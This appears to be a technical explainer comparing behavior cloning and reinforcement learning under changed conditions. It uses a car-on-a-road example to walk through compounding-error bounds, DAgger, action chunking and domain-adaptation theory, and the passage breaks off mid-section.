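# Supervised Learning from Past Data and Reinforcement Learning under Changed Conditions

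## Learning from recorded examples and learning from consequences

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a computer program from data instead of writing its rules by hand. In supervised learning, the program receives examples that pair an input with the correct output, and training adjusts the program until its outputs match. In reinforcement learning (RL), the program acts and receives a reward, a number that scores what follows, instead of the correct output. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Either method can produce a program that drives a car or times a traffic light, but the program may fail when conditions differ from those of its training.

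A common argument is that RL copes better with changed conditions because it "reacts to the current state", while a model trained on past data can only repeat the past. This is partly right, but explaining which part requires some terms, which can all be illustrated with a single car on a two-lane main road with a traffic light at the far end.

### State, policy and environment

The *state* is the situation the car faces at one moment, including its position between the lane markings, its speed, the distance to the car ahead, and the color of the light. An *action* is what the controls do next, such as setting a steering angle or braking lightly. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the sensors observe of the state to an action. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The *environment* is everything outside the policy, including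 the road surface, tires, weather, and other drivers.

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes how these parts fit together. At each time step, the policy receives the state and selects an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. One run, from the start of the road to the light, is a *trajectory*. The whole arrangement is called a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain everything from the past that helps to predict what comes next. The state must therefore include speed as well as position, because a car at 30 km/h and a car at 80 km/h in the same spot have different futures. Real sensors rarely deliver a full state; a parked van may hide a cyclist, for example. The policy then works from a partial observation, and engineers often add recent camera frames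 or some form of memory to make up for what is missing.

### Two training objectives

Suppose a skilled driver covers the road a few hundred times while a recorder stores the state and the driver's action ten times a second. *Behavior cloning* is supervised learning of a policy from these state-action pairs. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the method as learning the mapping from states to actions directly, with no explicit model of the reward behind the expert's choices. Training cuts the trajectories into separate pairs, shuffles them, and compares the policy's steering with the driver's, one pair at a time. A loss function, $\ell$, measures the mismatch; for steering angles it can be the squared difference.

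Write $\pi^*$ for the human's policy, $\pi$ for the policy in training, and $d_{\pi^*}$ for the distribution of states that the human's driving produces, meaning how often each situation turns up. In the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cloning looks for

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

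In words: find the policy that disagrees least with the human, on average, over the states the human reached.

RL needs no human recording. Engineers write a reward function $r$ instead. It might add a little for each meter of progress, subtract a little for harsh braking, and subtract a lot for leaving the road. The policy then drives, usually in a simulator, since a half-trained policy on a real road is a danger to everyone. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the objective, which training tries to maximize:

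$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\pi}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $p_\pi$ is the distribution of trajectories when $\pi$ drives, and $H$ is the last time step. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The goal is to find the policy that collects the most total reward, on average, when it drives. The most direct methods, policy gradients, run the current policy for a batch of trajectories, add up the reward that followed each action, and shift the parameters so that actions with better-than-usual consequences become more probable. They then collect a new batch with the updated policy.

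The cloning formula compares one action with one recorded action, while the RL sum covers everything that happens afterwards. A steering angle that looks harmless now but puts a wheel on the verge three seconds later therefore lowers the RL total.

They also differ in the distribution given by the subscript. The distribution $d_{\pi^*}$ stays the same during training because the recordings are already made, but $p_\pi$ changes with every update to $\pi$ because a policy that steers differently ends up in different places. *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, by Barto and Dietterich, treats this as one of the main contrasts between the two approaches. Supervised learning assumes inputs from one fixed distribution, while in RL the learner's own choices determine what it gets to learn from. A drawback of RL is that the system has to try alternatives, including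 bad ones, to find out which is better, because a reward shows how well things went but not what the right action would have been.

### Data from a log and data from practice

*On-policy data* come from states that the policy in training reached by itself. Standard, online RL produces them constantly. Some RL methods also reuse trajectories from earlier versions of the policy. *Offline RL*, another branch, trains from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards, with no new interaction. The objective is still the sum of rewards above, as Levine and colleagues stress, but the policy acts only after training is over.

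For the car, offline RL means that the recorder stores rewards too, perhaps from many drivers of mixed skill. If one driver takes the bend smoothly but brakes late for the light, and another does the reverse, training can in principle combine the good half of each drive into a policy better than either. To do so, it has to estimate what would have happened if, for example, the first driver had braked a second earlier. The log may contain nothing close to an answer, and a policy that acts differently from the recorded drivers will meet states they did not. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the safety of offline RL to how much of the range of relevant situations the dataset covers. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places offline methods on a continuum between behavior cloning and RL, according to how tightly they hold the policy to the recorded behavior,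 so a policy labeled "RL" may never have practiced.

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced, uses the opposite mixture. The policy drives, an expert then labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken, and supervised learning runs again on the enlarged dataset. The policy therefore learns from states it reached itself, but the target is still an action to copy. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) does something similar without an expert. It trains a trajectory-prediction model on the model's own drifted rollouts, with the future in the original log as the target.

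### Two kinds of changed condition

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which the model is used. It can arise in two quite different ways, which people often conflate when arguing about RL.

Barto and Dietterich give the example of a cloned policy that steers slightly too far to the right on a highway. The car is at the edge of the road when the policy makes a mistake, and the right wheels leave the pavement. The human teacher never did this, so the training data contain no example of what to do next, and the car could leave the road completely. This is called *policy-induced shift*. The road hasn't changed, but the policy's own actions have led it into states the expert never visited, where further mistakes are more likely (hence the term compounding error).

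*Environment change* can occur even if the policy drives just as the human did. For example, the authorities might cut the speed limit from 80 to 50, a road crew might lay slicker asphalt, or a new factory might fill the road with trucks at six every morning. To check whether the environment has changed, we can imagine recording the original driver again. If the new recordings would look like the old ones, the environment is the same, and any unfamiliar states come from the policy's own actions.

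Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, draw a similar line. They list five components of the interaction that can change. For the car, examples might be:

- the initial state (the trip begins from a different side street)
- the observation mechanism (fog, a dirty lens)
- the way the policy's commands turn into actions (a worn steering motor)
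- the dynamics (ice)
- the reward (a new penalty for noise)

A policy can also reach situations its data do not cover while the environment stays the same. Wibowo and colleagues use "distributional shift" only for cases where at least one component has changed, and they do not count reaching such situations, by itself, as evidence of a change. Common usage is broader and also includes the drifting car on the unchanged road.

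Some cases are borderline. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes exogenous changes, which arise independently of a deployed model, from changes that the model causes. Other drivers might notice that the automated car always yields and start cutting in front of it. The policy caused this change in their behavior, but the change still counts as environment change because the same action in the same state now has a different result.

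### What "reacts to the current state" bundles together

Taken literally, the phrase is about whether the policy observes the current state when it acts. Both RL policies and cloned policies do. Both are functions from observation to action, and they can share the same network design and cameras. When the car ahead brakes, both receive the shorter distance at the next time step and output a new action. The cloned policy computes that action from the new observation rather than replaying the recording, so the literal reading can't explain any difference between the two.

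*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) adds the qualification that a cloned policy tends to rely on its own previous action if that action is among its inputs. This happens because a human who is braking now was almost certainly braking a moment ago. At a yellow light, a car with such a policy may brake once by mistake and then keep braking, because training has given too little weight to the state of the light, even though that is also among the inputs.

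The methods also differ in whose driving produced the states in the training data. Cloning uses states the human reached, while online RL uses states the policy itself reached. An untrained policy drives badly, so the simulated car will have run onto the verge many times before training ends. This difference bears directly on policy-induced shift, but it isn't specific to RL, since DAgger has the same advantage and offline RL lacks it.

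The two methods also differ in their training targets. Recorded actions cover only the situations in which somebody recorded them, while a reward function can score any state the simulated car gets into, including ones no sensible driver would enter. Barto and Dietterich point out that a system that receives a large negative reward for a crash can learn to avoid both the crash and the risky positions near the lane edge that tend to come before it. Training on outcomes can also produce a policy better than the best human's, which copying alone does not aim to do. These results depend on the reward function. If it rewards speed and has no penalty for tailgating, training will tend to produce tailgating.

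Most RL systems do not keep learning in use, although the word "reacts" also suggests that the car notices the slick asphalt and relearns. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes the usual practice as "train-then-fix". Engineers train the policy in simulation, by self-play (practice against copies of itself) or on demonstrations, and then use it as a *frozen policy*, whose parameters no longer change. The paper's examples include the Go program AlphaGo, the racing program GT Sophy, and RL controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks (experimental fusion reactors). These prominent examples don't establish how common the practice is, but the paper treats it as the norm even while arguing against it. It cites Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, and the system that matches drivers with riders at the ride-hailing company Lyft as exceptions, because both keep updating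 from live feedback.

A frozen RL policy therefore drives on the main road under the new speed limit with the same parameters it had when it left the simulator. It may have a memory that lets its behavior shift during a drive, but it can relearn after a change only if someone keeps training it. Any advantage RL has on the road comes mostly from practice and scoring before deployment.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

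Tests of driving policies also differ in whether they use recorded states or states the policy itself produced. An *open-loop test* gives the policy recorded states and scores its output, but that output doesn't affect the next input. If the policy steers toward the ditch at second 12, the input at second 13 is still the view from the middle of the lane, because the human driver was there. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that scores a four-second driving plan from one logged frame. NAVSIM's second version adds a further plan from views near the human driver's later position. Neither version gives the policy a view that its own plan produced.

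A *closed-loop test* lets the policy act and scores what happens in the states it reaches. The simulator renders each camera view from the car's actual position, even if the car has left the road. *DriveE2E* (2025) adds that it matters where the car's observations come from and what controls the other vehicles. Its own benchmark simulates the observations but moves the other vehicles along their recorded paths, so the car behind does not brake if the test car slows unexpectedly.

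Spencer and colleagues note that in ordinary supervised learning, a low error on held-out recordings is good evidence of a low error in use. This inference fails once a policy's actions affect its later inputs. An open-loop test, which scores the policy on recorded inputs, therefore detects almost none of the shift that the policy itself causes. A closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions affect its next inputs, can expose that kind of failure, but a simulator built from last year's road will not show what happens under this year's speed limit.

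### What each method takes for granted

Like other supervised learning, cloning assumes that the examples are independent samples from one fixed distribution and that the inputs in use come from that same distribution. Santana acknowledges that treating each state-action pair as independent is a convenience, since consecutive moments of a drive are related. A more serious problem, identified by Ross and colleagues, is that the policy's action affects its next input, so the assumptions fail as soon as the policy starts driving.

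RL drops that assumption but makes others. The standard theory assumes a stationary decision process, in which the probabilities of each result of an action in a given state do not change over time. Behdin and colleagues say this rarely holds in deployment. The reward also has to measure what people want from the car, and if training happens in a simulator, the simulator has to resemble the road. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) criticizes RL driving methods for relying on handcrafted rewards, being hard to tune, and often suffering from a *sim-to-real gap*, a loss of performance between simulator and reality. Simulated friction, vehicle mass, sensor delay, images and traffic can all be slightly wrong. The models of other drivers may be cloned from recorded driving. *Flow-ERD* (2026) describes how such models train on logged contexts but then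 run on their own earlier outputs, which exposes them to the same drift as the cloned car.

| Method | What it assumes | What breaks the assumption on the main road |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Recorded pairs are independent samples from one fixed distribution, and the car will meet that same distribution in use | The policy's own errors carry the car to positions no human recorded; the road or its rules change after the recording |
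| Offline RL | The log covers the states and actions that the new policy will choose; its rewards are correct; the environment is stationary | The policy prefers an action that no recorded driver tried; the log predates a change |
| Online RL in a simulator | The decision process is stationary | A new speed limit, worn tires, different traffic |
| | The reward scores what people want | A missing penalty, such as one for tailgating; goals that change later |
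| | The simulator is faithful to the road | Wrong friction or sensor delay; simulated drivers who do not behave like real ones |

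## Theory: how a copied policy's errors carry it away from its training data

A cloned policy can match its teacher on 999 of every 1,000 held-out recorded states and still drive badly, because the recordings contain only states that the teacher reached. Published mathematical bounds on how much worse the driving can be than the test score range from a constant factor, whatever the length of the drive, to one that grows exponentially with it. The bounds differ because they rest on different assumptions about the teacher, the policy and the vehicle. All of them assume a fixed environment, so the policy's own actions cause all of the shift away from the recorded states.

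### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of cloning errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross and colleagues restated the result a year later. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a drive (the *horizon*), and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost when $\pi$ drives. Let $\epsilon$ be the clone's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the probability that it picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the steps of the expert's drives. Then

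$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound comes from comparing two identical cars that start in the same place and meet the same traffic, one driven by the expert and the other by the clone. Until the clone first picks a different action, both cars are in the same state, so the clone's error rate is still the one measured on the expert's drives. The chance that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once in $T$ steps is therefore at most $T\epsilon$. After the first disagreement, the clone may be in states for which it has no training data. In the worst case, it incurs a loss of 1 on every remaining step, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying this loss by the chance of a disagreement gives $T^2\epsilon$.

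A classifier that labels $T$ unrelated photographs with error rate $\epsilon$ makes $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average. The extra factor of $T$ appears because the clone's outputs determine its later inputs.

Suppose that at every step the clone has a 0.001 chance of steering off the road, and that it never gets back. The car is still on the road after step $t$ with probability $(1-\epsilon)^t$, so the expected number of steps it spends off the road is

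$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^{t}\right)$$

| Length of drive | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step | Steps lost if the first mistake is permanent | Bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps (10 seconds at ten actions a second) | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 steps (100 seconds) | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

On a drive ten times as long, the policy loses about 75 times as many steps. It would score 99.9 percent on an open-loop test using the expert's recordings whether its mistakes were permanent or harmless.

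Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, since some problems do produce quadratic growth. They cite an example from sequence prediction, where a model learns to predict each symbol from the correct previous symbol but in use has to work from its own previous output. After one error, its later outputs stay wrong until another error cancels the first. In a long enough sequence, about half of the outputs are wrong, however small $\epsilon$ is. But $T^2\epsilon$ is an upper limit, and a clone that drifts a few centimeters and drifts back loses far less. The total loss therefore depends on how much loss a single mistake leads to.

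### DAgger and the cost of recovery

DAgger, introduced by Ross and colleagues, addresses the problem by having the expert label states that the learner itself reached. Training starts with an ordinary clone of the expert. In each round, engineers run the current policy, add the newly labeled states to the data from all earlier rounds, and use supervised learning to fit a new policy to the combined data. After a set number of rounds, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

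Early policies can be so poor that they spend their time in situations a competent policy would never encounter. The expert can therefore do part of the driving in the early rounds, taking a smaller share each round. In the paper's tests, which included a kart-racing game, the simplest schedule, in which the expert drove only in the first round, often did best. Training on the data from all rounds, rather than only the newest batch, keeps a policy from returning to earlier mistakes as it corrects its latest ones.

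After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with the horizon, and $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy in the class achieves on the states from all $N$ rounds. The *recoverability* term $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If a good driver could bring the car back to the lane within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant even on a long road. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ if the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, and the bound is then quadratic in $T$ again.

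The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. At first the expert drives all $T$ steps. Then the policy drives the first step, then the first two, and so on until it drives all of them. Each swap changes who chooses one action. The policy's choice differs from the expert's at a rate of $\epsilon$, its error rate on the states it reaches itself, and each difference adds at most $u$. The $T$ swaps therefore add at most $uT\epsilon$.

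If $u$ is 3 and the error rate is 0.001, this part of the bound is 3 lost steps in 1,000, compared with 368 in the example above. Expert labels would not have helped in that example, where $u$ is close to $T$, because the expert cannot demonstrate a recovery once the car has left the road for good. The comparison also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, since $\epsilon_N$ may exceed the clone's $\epsilon$ because the same network now has to fit a wider range of states.

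Since DAgger is still supervised learning and uses no reward, the improvement from $T^2\epsilon$ to $uT\epsilon$ comes entirely from on-policy data.

### From disagreement to cost

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the weakness of this approach with a car on a road along a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's label is always "straight ahead", which is very easy to predict, so a policy that drives off the cliff at once may score well on agreement.

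Their remedy, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), records costs as well as actions. The current policy drives until a random moment, when the car tries some action. The expert then drives the rest of the way while the recorder adds up the cost, which is called the action's *cost-to-go*. Supervised learning then fits a policy that chooses actions with a low cost-to-go, and the cycle repeats. An action now carries a high cost if even the expert would crash after it.

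AggreVaTe still has a flaw, because it scores actions by the expert's cost-to-go, but no expert takes over after deployment. Suppose two roads lead to the same destination, a short, narrow one between cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert can handle the narrow road and is quicker on it, so its cost-to-go favors that road. AggreVaTe may send the car that way even if no policy in the class can stay on the road, and the car eventually falls. A method that scored each road by what happens when the learned policy itself drives would choose the longer one.

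Theorists have to convert a clone's error on the expert's states into a performance loss on the states the clone itself reaches. Online RL doesn't need this conversion, because its objective already averages over the states that its own policy reaches.

Learning from rewards has two drawbacks. It requires exploration, or trial and error, and credit assignment, which means working out which actions caused a good or bad result. Suppose a simulated car earns a reward only for completing a merge that takes ten correct choices in a row, with three options each time. Random behavior succeeds about once in 59,000 attempts, and every attempt before the first success scores the same. One demonstration would have supplied all ten choices. Credit assignment is difficult because if the car crashes at step 900, its total reward falls, but the total alone doesn't show which action caused the crash. A basic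 policy-gradient method makes all 900 actions less likely and relies on averages over many drives to separate the harmful action from the harmless ones. A small penalty for driving near the lane edge would ease both problems, but each term added to the reward could reinforce the wrong behavior.

### When cloning scales linearly

A natural reading of the quadratic bound is that cloning is inferior in principle to any method with on-policy labels. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute this. They assume that the expert is deterministic, so the same state always produces the same action. They assume *realizability*, meaning that the class of policies that training searches contains the expert's own. And they assume that the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, as nearly all neural-network policies do. Training minimizes the logarithmic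 loss, which is $\log(1/\pi(a \mid s))$ summed over the recorded steps and is large wherever the policy gave the recorded action a low probability. With $n$ demonstrated drives and a cost of at most 1 per step,

$$J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi^*) \le 8T\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ is a small probability that the bound fails. For neural networks, there are infinitely many candidates, so another measure of complexity replaces the count. The extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. If the total cost of a drive has a fixed cap, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the bound does not depend on $T$.

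This is consistent with the older theorem, which takes the error rate $\epsilon$ as given and allows for the most damaging pattern of errors, with one early mistake in each of many drives. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that a drive contains any disagreement with the expert. Suppose training chooses among a million deterministic policies and keeps one that matches the expert on all 1,000 demonstrated drives. A policy that would disagree with the expert somewhere on 2 percent of drives has a $0.98^{1000}$ chance of matching the expert on all 1,000, or about two in a billion. Even if all million policies were that bad, the chance that any would match is below 0.2 percent. The chosen policy therefore almost certainly completes at least 98 percent of drives exactly as the expert would. The average extra cost is then at most 2 steps in a drive of 100 steps, or 20 in a drive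 of 1,000.

Moving from the expert's states to the clone's does not weaken the guarantee here because, as in the earlier example of the two cars, both trajectories are the same until the first disagreement. With a perfect fit, counting mismatches would give a similar guarantee. The logarithmic loss preserves it when optimization stops slightly short of the best fit, and also allows for experts who randomize. For those experts, however, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$, even with online labels, unless a single deviation from the expert changes the total cost very little.

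Foster and colleagues also construct a small problem, with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which mistakes are easy to recover from. Every imitation method, with or without online labels, falls short of the expert there by at least a constant times $T/n$. Without further assumptions, therefore, no online method can improve on cloning in every case. Online methods can still do better in particular cases. DAgger does so when every time step has its own parameters, and in a two-step task they describe, where the expert's first action is very hard to predict but the correction afterwards is easy. They expect online labels to help in practice, for reasons that the horizon alone does not explain.

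Their experiments varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. Two of the tasks were Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies. The experts were networks trained by RL that always took their most likely action. The clones had the same architecture with fresh random parameters, so the policy class contained the expert. Rewards were rescaled to keep the expert's total at 1. As the horizon grew, the gap between clone and expert stayed roughly constant in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. The gap grew slightly in a toy driving game on a grid of lanes and obstacles, and clearly in a task of closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute both increases to the experts being more complex at longer horizons, and the size of the experts' network weights supports this.

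These tests show what happens when the assumptions hold, but the assumptions often fail. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examines tasks in which the learner observes only part of the state. It reports strong dependence on the horizon for cloning and weaker dependence for DAgger, even after adjusting for how well each policy predicted the expert's actions. It suggests that a policy class that can't represent the expert may be a more basic cause of compounding error than a shortage of demonstrations. For example, a human driver who has heard a siren acts on information that a camera-only policy lacks, so no such policy can represent that driver exactly. Foster and colleagues' analysis is compatible with this explanation, since the extra factor of $T$ returns under one common measure of how far the class falls short of the expert.

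The comparison between interaction and cloning also depends on how expert data is counted. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrated drives, so a drive with 1,000 labeled steps counts as one. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts individual labels. Its algorithm runs the current policy, picks one state the policy reached, and gets the expert's action for that state. By this measure, interaction provably needs fewer labels than cloning as long as mistakes are easy to recover from.

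### Continuous actions and exponential growth

A steering angle is a real number, so a learned policy essentially never reproduces one exactly. It might output 2.013 degrees where the driver chose 2.011. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that this undermines both earlier analyses. If any mismatch counts as an error, the error rate is 1 and the $T^2\epsilon$ bound is too loose to be useful. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help either, because it requires a policy that exactly reproduces most of the expert's drives. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, for a simple family of smooth functions, $n$ examples can reduce the average distance from the right answer to about $1/n$ while the probability of a mismatch stays at 1. Rounding the angles to a grid doesn't solve the problem, because the rounding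 errors can compound too.

The outcome then depends on whether small distances shrink or grow as the car moves. In a toy model, let $x$ be the car's offset from the center line. The next offset is either $1.05x$ or $-1.05x$, plus the steering correction, depending on a property of the vehicle that the learner doesn't know. The expert knows the vehicle and has kept the car exactly in the center, so the recordings show only zero steering at zero offset. Near the center, a smooth policy's steering correction is approximately $kx$ for some number $k$. Each step then multiplies the offset by $1.05+k$ in one kind of vehicle and by $-1.05+k$ in the other. No choice of $k$ keeps both factors below 1.05 in size. With $k=-1.05$, for example, the first factor is 0 but the second is $-2.1$. Even with the best choice, $k=0$, an initial error of one millimeter grows to 13 centimeters after 100 steps and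 17 meters after 200.

The car in the toy model is unstable if nobody steers, so it is perhaps unsurprising that errors grow. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove the result for systems that are *open-loop stable*, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially even without feedback. The system is also stable under the expert's control. Their construction uses two possible systems that produce identical expert data. A smooth policy that copies the expert in the direction the data cover must respond in a way that makes one of the two systems unstable in a direction the data do not cover. When the policy is used, its error is at least on the order of $1.05^T$ times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a fixed ceiling.

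The theorem covers every algorithm that learns only from the expert's data and returns a "simple" policy, meaning one that is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has any random noise independent of that state. This includes offline RL, even when the reward is given, because the learner can't test the system to find out which one it has. This is perhaps the clearest theoretical evidence that a reward does not keep a policy from drifting when it was trained without interacting with the system. If the system is unstable without feedback, exponential error growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any kind of policy trained on the expert's data alone.

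Simulations of the stable construction behaved as the theorem predicts. For an ordinary cloned network, the error on held-out expert data fell during training while the error in use rose. Random control inputs did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end, because their errors did not accumulate. The theorem describes a worst case, however, and clones in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth in error. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning has limited compounding error if the expert's actions stabilize the system and its recorded states spread out enough to show how it responds to small deviations.

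### Chunks of actions and disturbed demonstrations

Many robot policies use *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and the robot carries out several of them before the policy receives a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can remove the exponential growth. If the system is open-loop stable, deviations shrink on their own while the robot carries out a chunk, because the policy cannot respond to them and amplify them. With long enough chunks, and a policy that would stabilize some model of the system, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, whatever the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system's stability.

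In this setting, a cloned policy improves by reacting to the current state less often, because its reactions cause the instability. This is in tension with the idea that such reactions keep a policy safe. In a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that executing somewhat longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while predicting long chunks and executing only the first action did not have the same effect. The robot's low-level controller steered it toward commanded positions, which made the system stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal without such a controller, chunking was disastrous.

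Their remedy for unstable systems is to change the demonstrations. The expert drives while a device adds small random disturbances to the controls, and the recorder stores the action the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers. Training uses a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed drives. If the dynamics and policies are smooth and the expert can recover from disturbances, the error in use is at most proportional to the horizon times the error on this mixture. In HalfCheetah the method performed about as well as DAgger, without running the learned policy to collect data. Using the disturbed actions as labels ruined the result. Deliberately disturbed expert data can therefore cover the states that a drifting policy reaches, as on-policy data can.

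*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunked policies, which commit to a sequence of actions, with *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but from an observation several steps old. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations, the delayed policies did as well or better. Part of the reason is that an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrators' actions better than the current one did. Chunking and delay both reduced compounding error, so committing to a sequence of actions was not essential. In some other tasks, a fixed delay did not account for all of chunking's benefit, but switching at random between different delays did. This suggests that a chunked policy also works like an average over several predictors.

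*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tests the theory's premise by measuring how an error spreads from individual states. Few states could be confidently identified as stable, and errors often grew where the measurement was clear. The paper recommends training explicitly on deviations to produce a policy that corrects its own errors, since ordinary imitation does not reliably teach this.

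The low-level controller also affects whether a cloned policy fails. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyzes robots whose controller pushes toward a commanded position and damps the motion. The bound on failure depends on the clone's validation error multiplied by the controller's amplification. It is tightest for soft, heavily damped settings and loosest for stiff, lightly damped ones. One controller setting can therefore give a lower validation error than another and still be more likely to fail.

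### How the assumptions fit together

The theorems are consistent with one another because each describes a different combination of expert, data and dynamics.

| Result | Main conditions | Extra cost or error over $T$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, Ross and Bagnell | Known rate of mismatches on the expert's states; nothing about recovery | Up to $T^2\epsilon$ |
| DAgger, Ross and colleagues | Expert labels on the policy's own states; one mistake costs at most $u$ | About $uT\epsilon_N$ |
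| Cloning, Foster and colleagues | Deterministic expert inside the policy class; shared parameters; exact agreement is learnable | Proportional to $T/n$ |
| Cloning or offline RL, Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; simple policy; narrow expert data; unknown dynamics | Exponential in the worst case, up to a ceiling |
| Chunked cloning, Zhang and colleagues | Continuous actions; system stable without feedback; long enough chunks | A constant times the error on expert data |
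| Cloning with disturbed demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues | Continuous actions; smooth system; expert recovers from disturbances | At most proportional to $T$ times the error on the mixed data |

Driving does not fit any row exactly. Steering and braking are continuous, human drivers are not deterministic, and they act on information that the policy's sensors miss, so the conditions for the linear result fail in several ways. A car's position in its lane is also unstable without feedback. A heading error of one degree moves the car sideways by about 1.7 centimeters for every meter it travels, and only steering brings it back, so long chunks of unrevised steering are a poor remedy. However, an ordinary driver corrects a small drift within a second or two, so $u$ is small for most mistakes and large for a few, such as pulling out in front of a truck. Under these conditions, the theory supports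 using data that show recoveries, whether from the policy's own driving or from disturbed demonstrations.

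## Theory: what happens when the environment itself changes

The bounds on cloning errors don't account for changes in the environment, which can make even a perfect copy of the teacher fail. Theorists have studied such changes separately for supervised learning and for RL. In both fields, the main bounds on a frozen model's loss depend on the size of the change and apply regardless of how the model was trained.

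### Changed inputs and changed answers

A cloned policy may encounter more rain in a new city than in its recordings, although the right way to drive in rain is the same in both places. Only the distribution of inputs has changed, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. In other cases, the right answer to the same input changes. If the speed limit drops from 80 to 50 and the cameras see no sign, the correct speed changes even though the camera view is the same. Tian (2024) calls this *posterior drift* in *Lecture 2*.

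Covariate shift has a standard remedy, *importance weighting*. Training multiplies the loss on each recorded example by the ratio of that input's probability in the new conditions to its probability in the old ones. The weighted average over old inputs then equals the plain average over new inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{new}}\big[\ell(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]$$

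If 100 of 1,000 recorded examples come from wet roads and 40 percent of driving in the new city is wet, reweighting gives each wet example a weight of 4 and each dry one a weight of 2/3. Because the 100 wet examples now count for much more than the others, the weighted set carries roughly as much information as 500 equally weighted examples. In some cases reweighting makes predictions considerably worse. It also can't add examples of snow if the recordings contain none, and it doesn't correct the recorded answers if the right answers have changed.

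Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, cover both kinds of change with one bound. They consider yes-or-no predictions, such as whether it is safe to overtake. Let $\epsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h)$ be the error rates of a rule $h$ under the old and new conditions. Apart from a term for limited samples, every rule in the class that training searches satisfies

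$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \epsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$$

The *divergence* $d$ measures how much the old and new inputs differ with respect to this class of rules. Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is $\tfrac{1}{2}d$. The other term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the error rates on the two domains for $h^*$, the single rule that has the lowest combined error.

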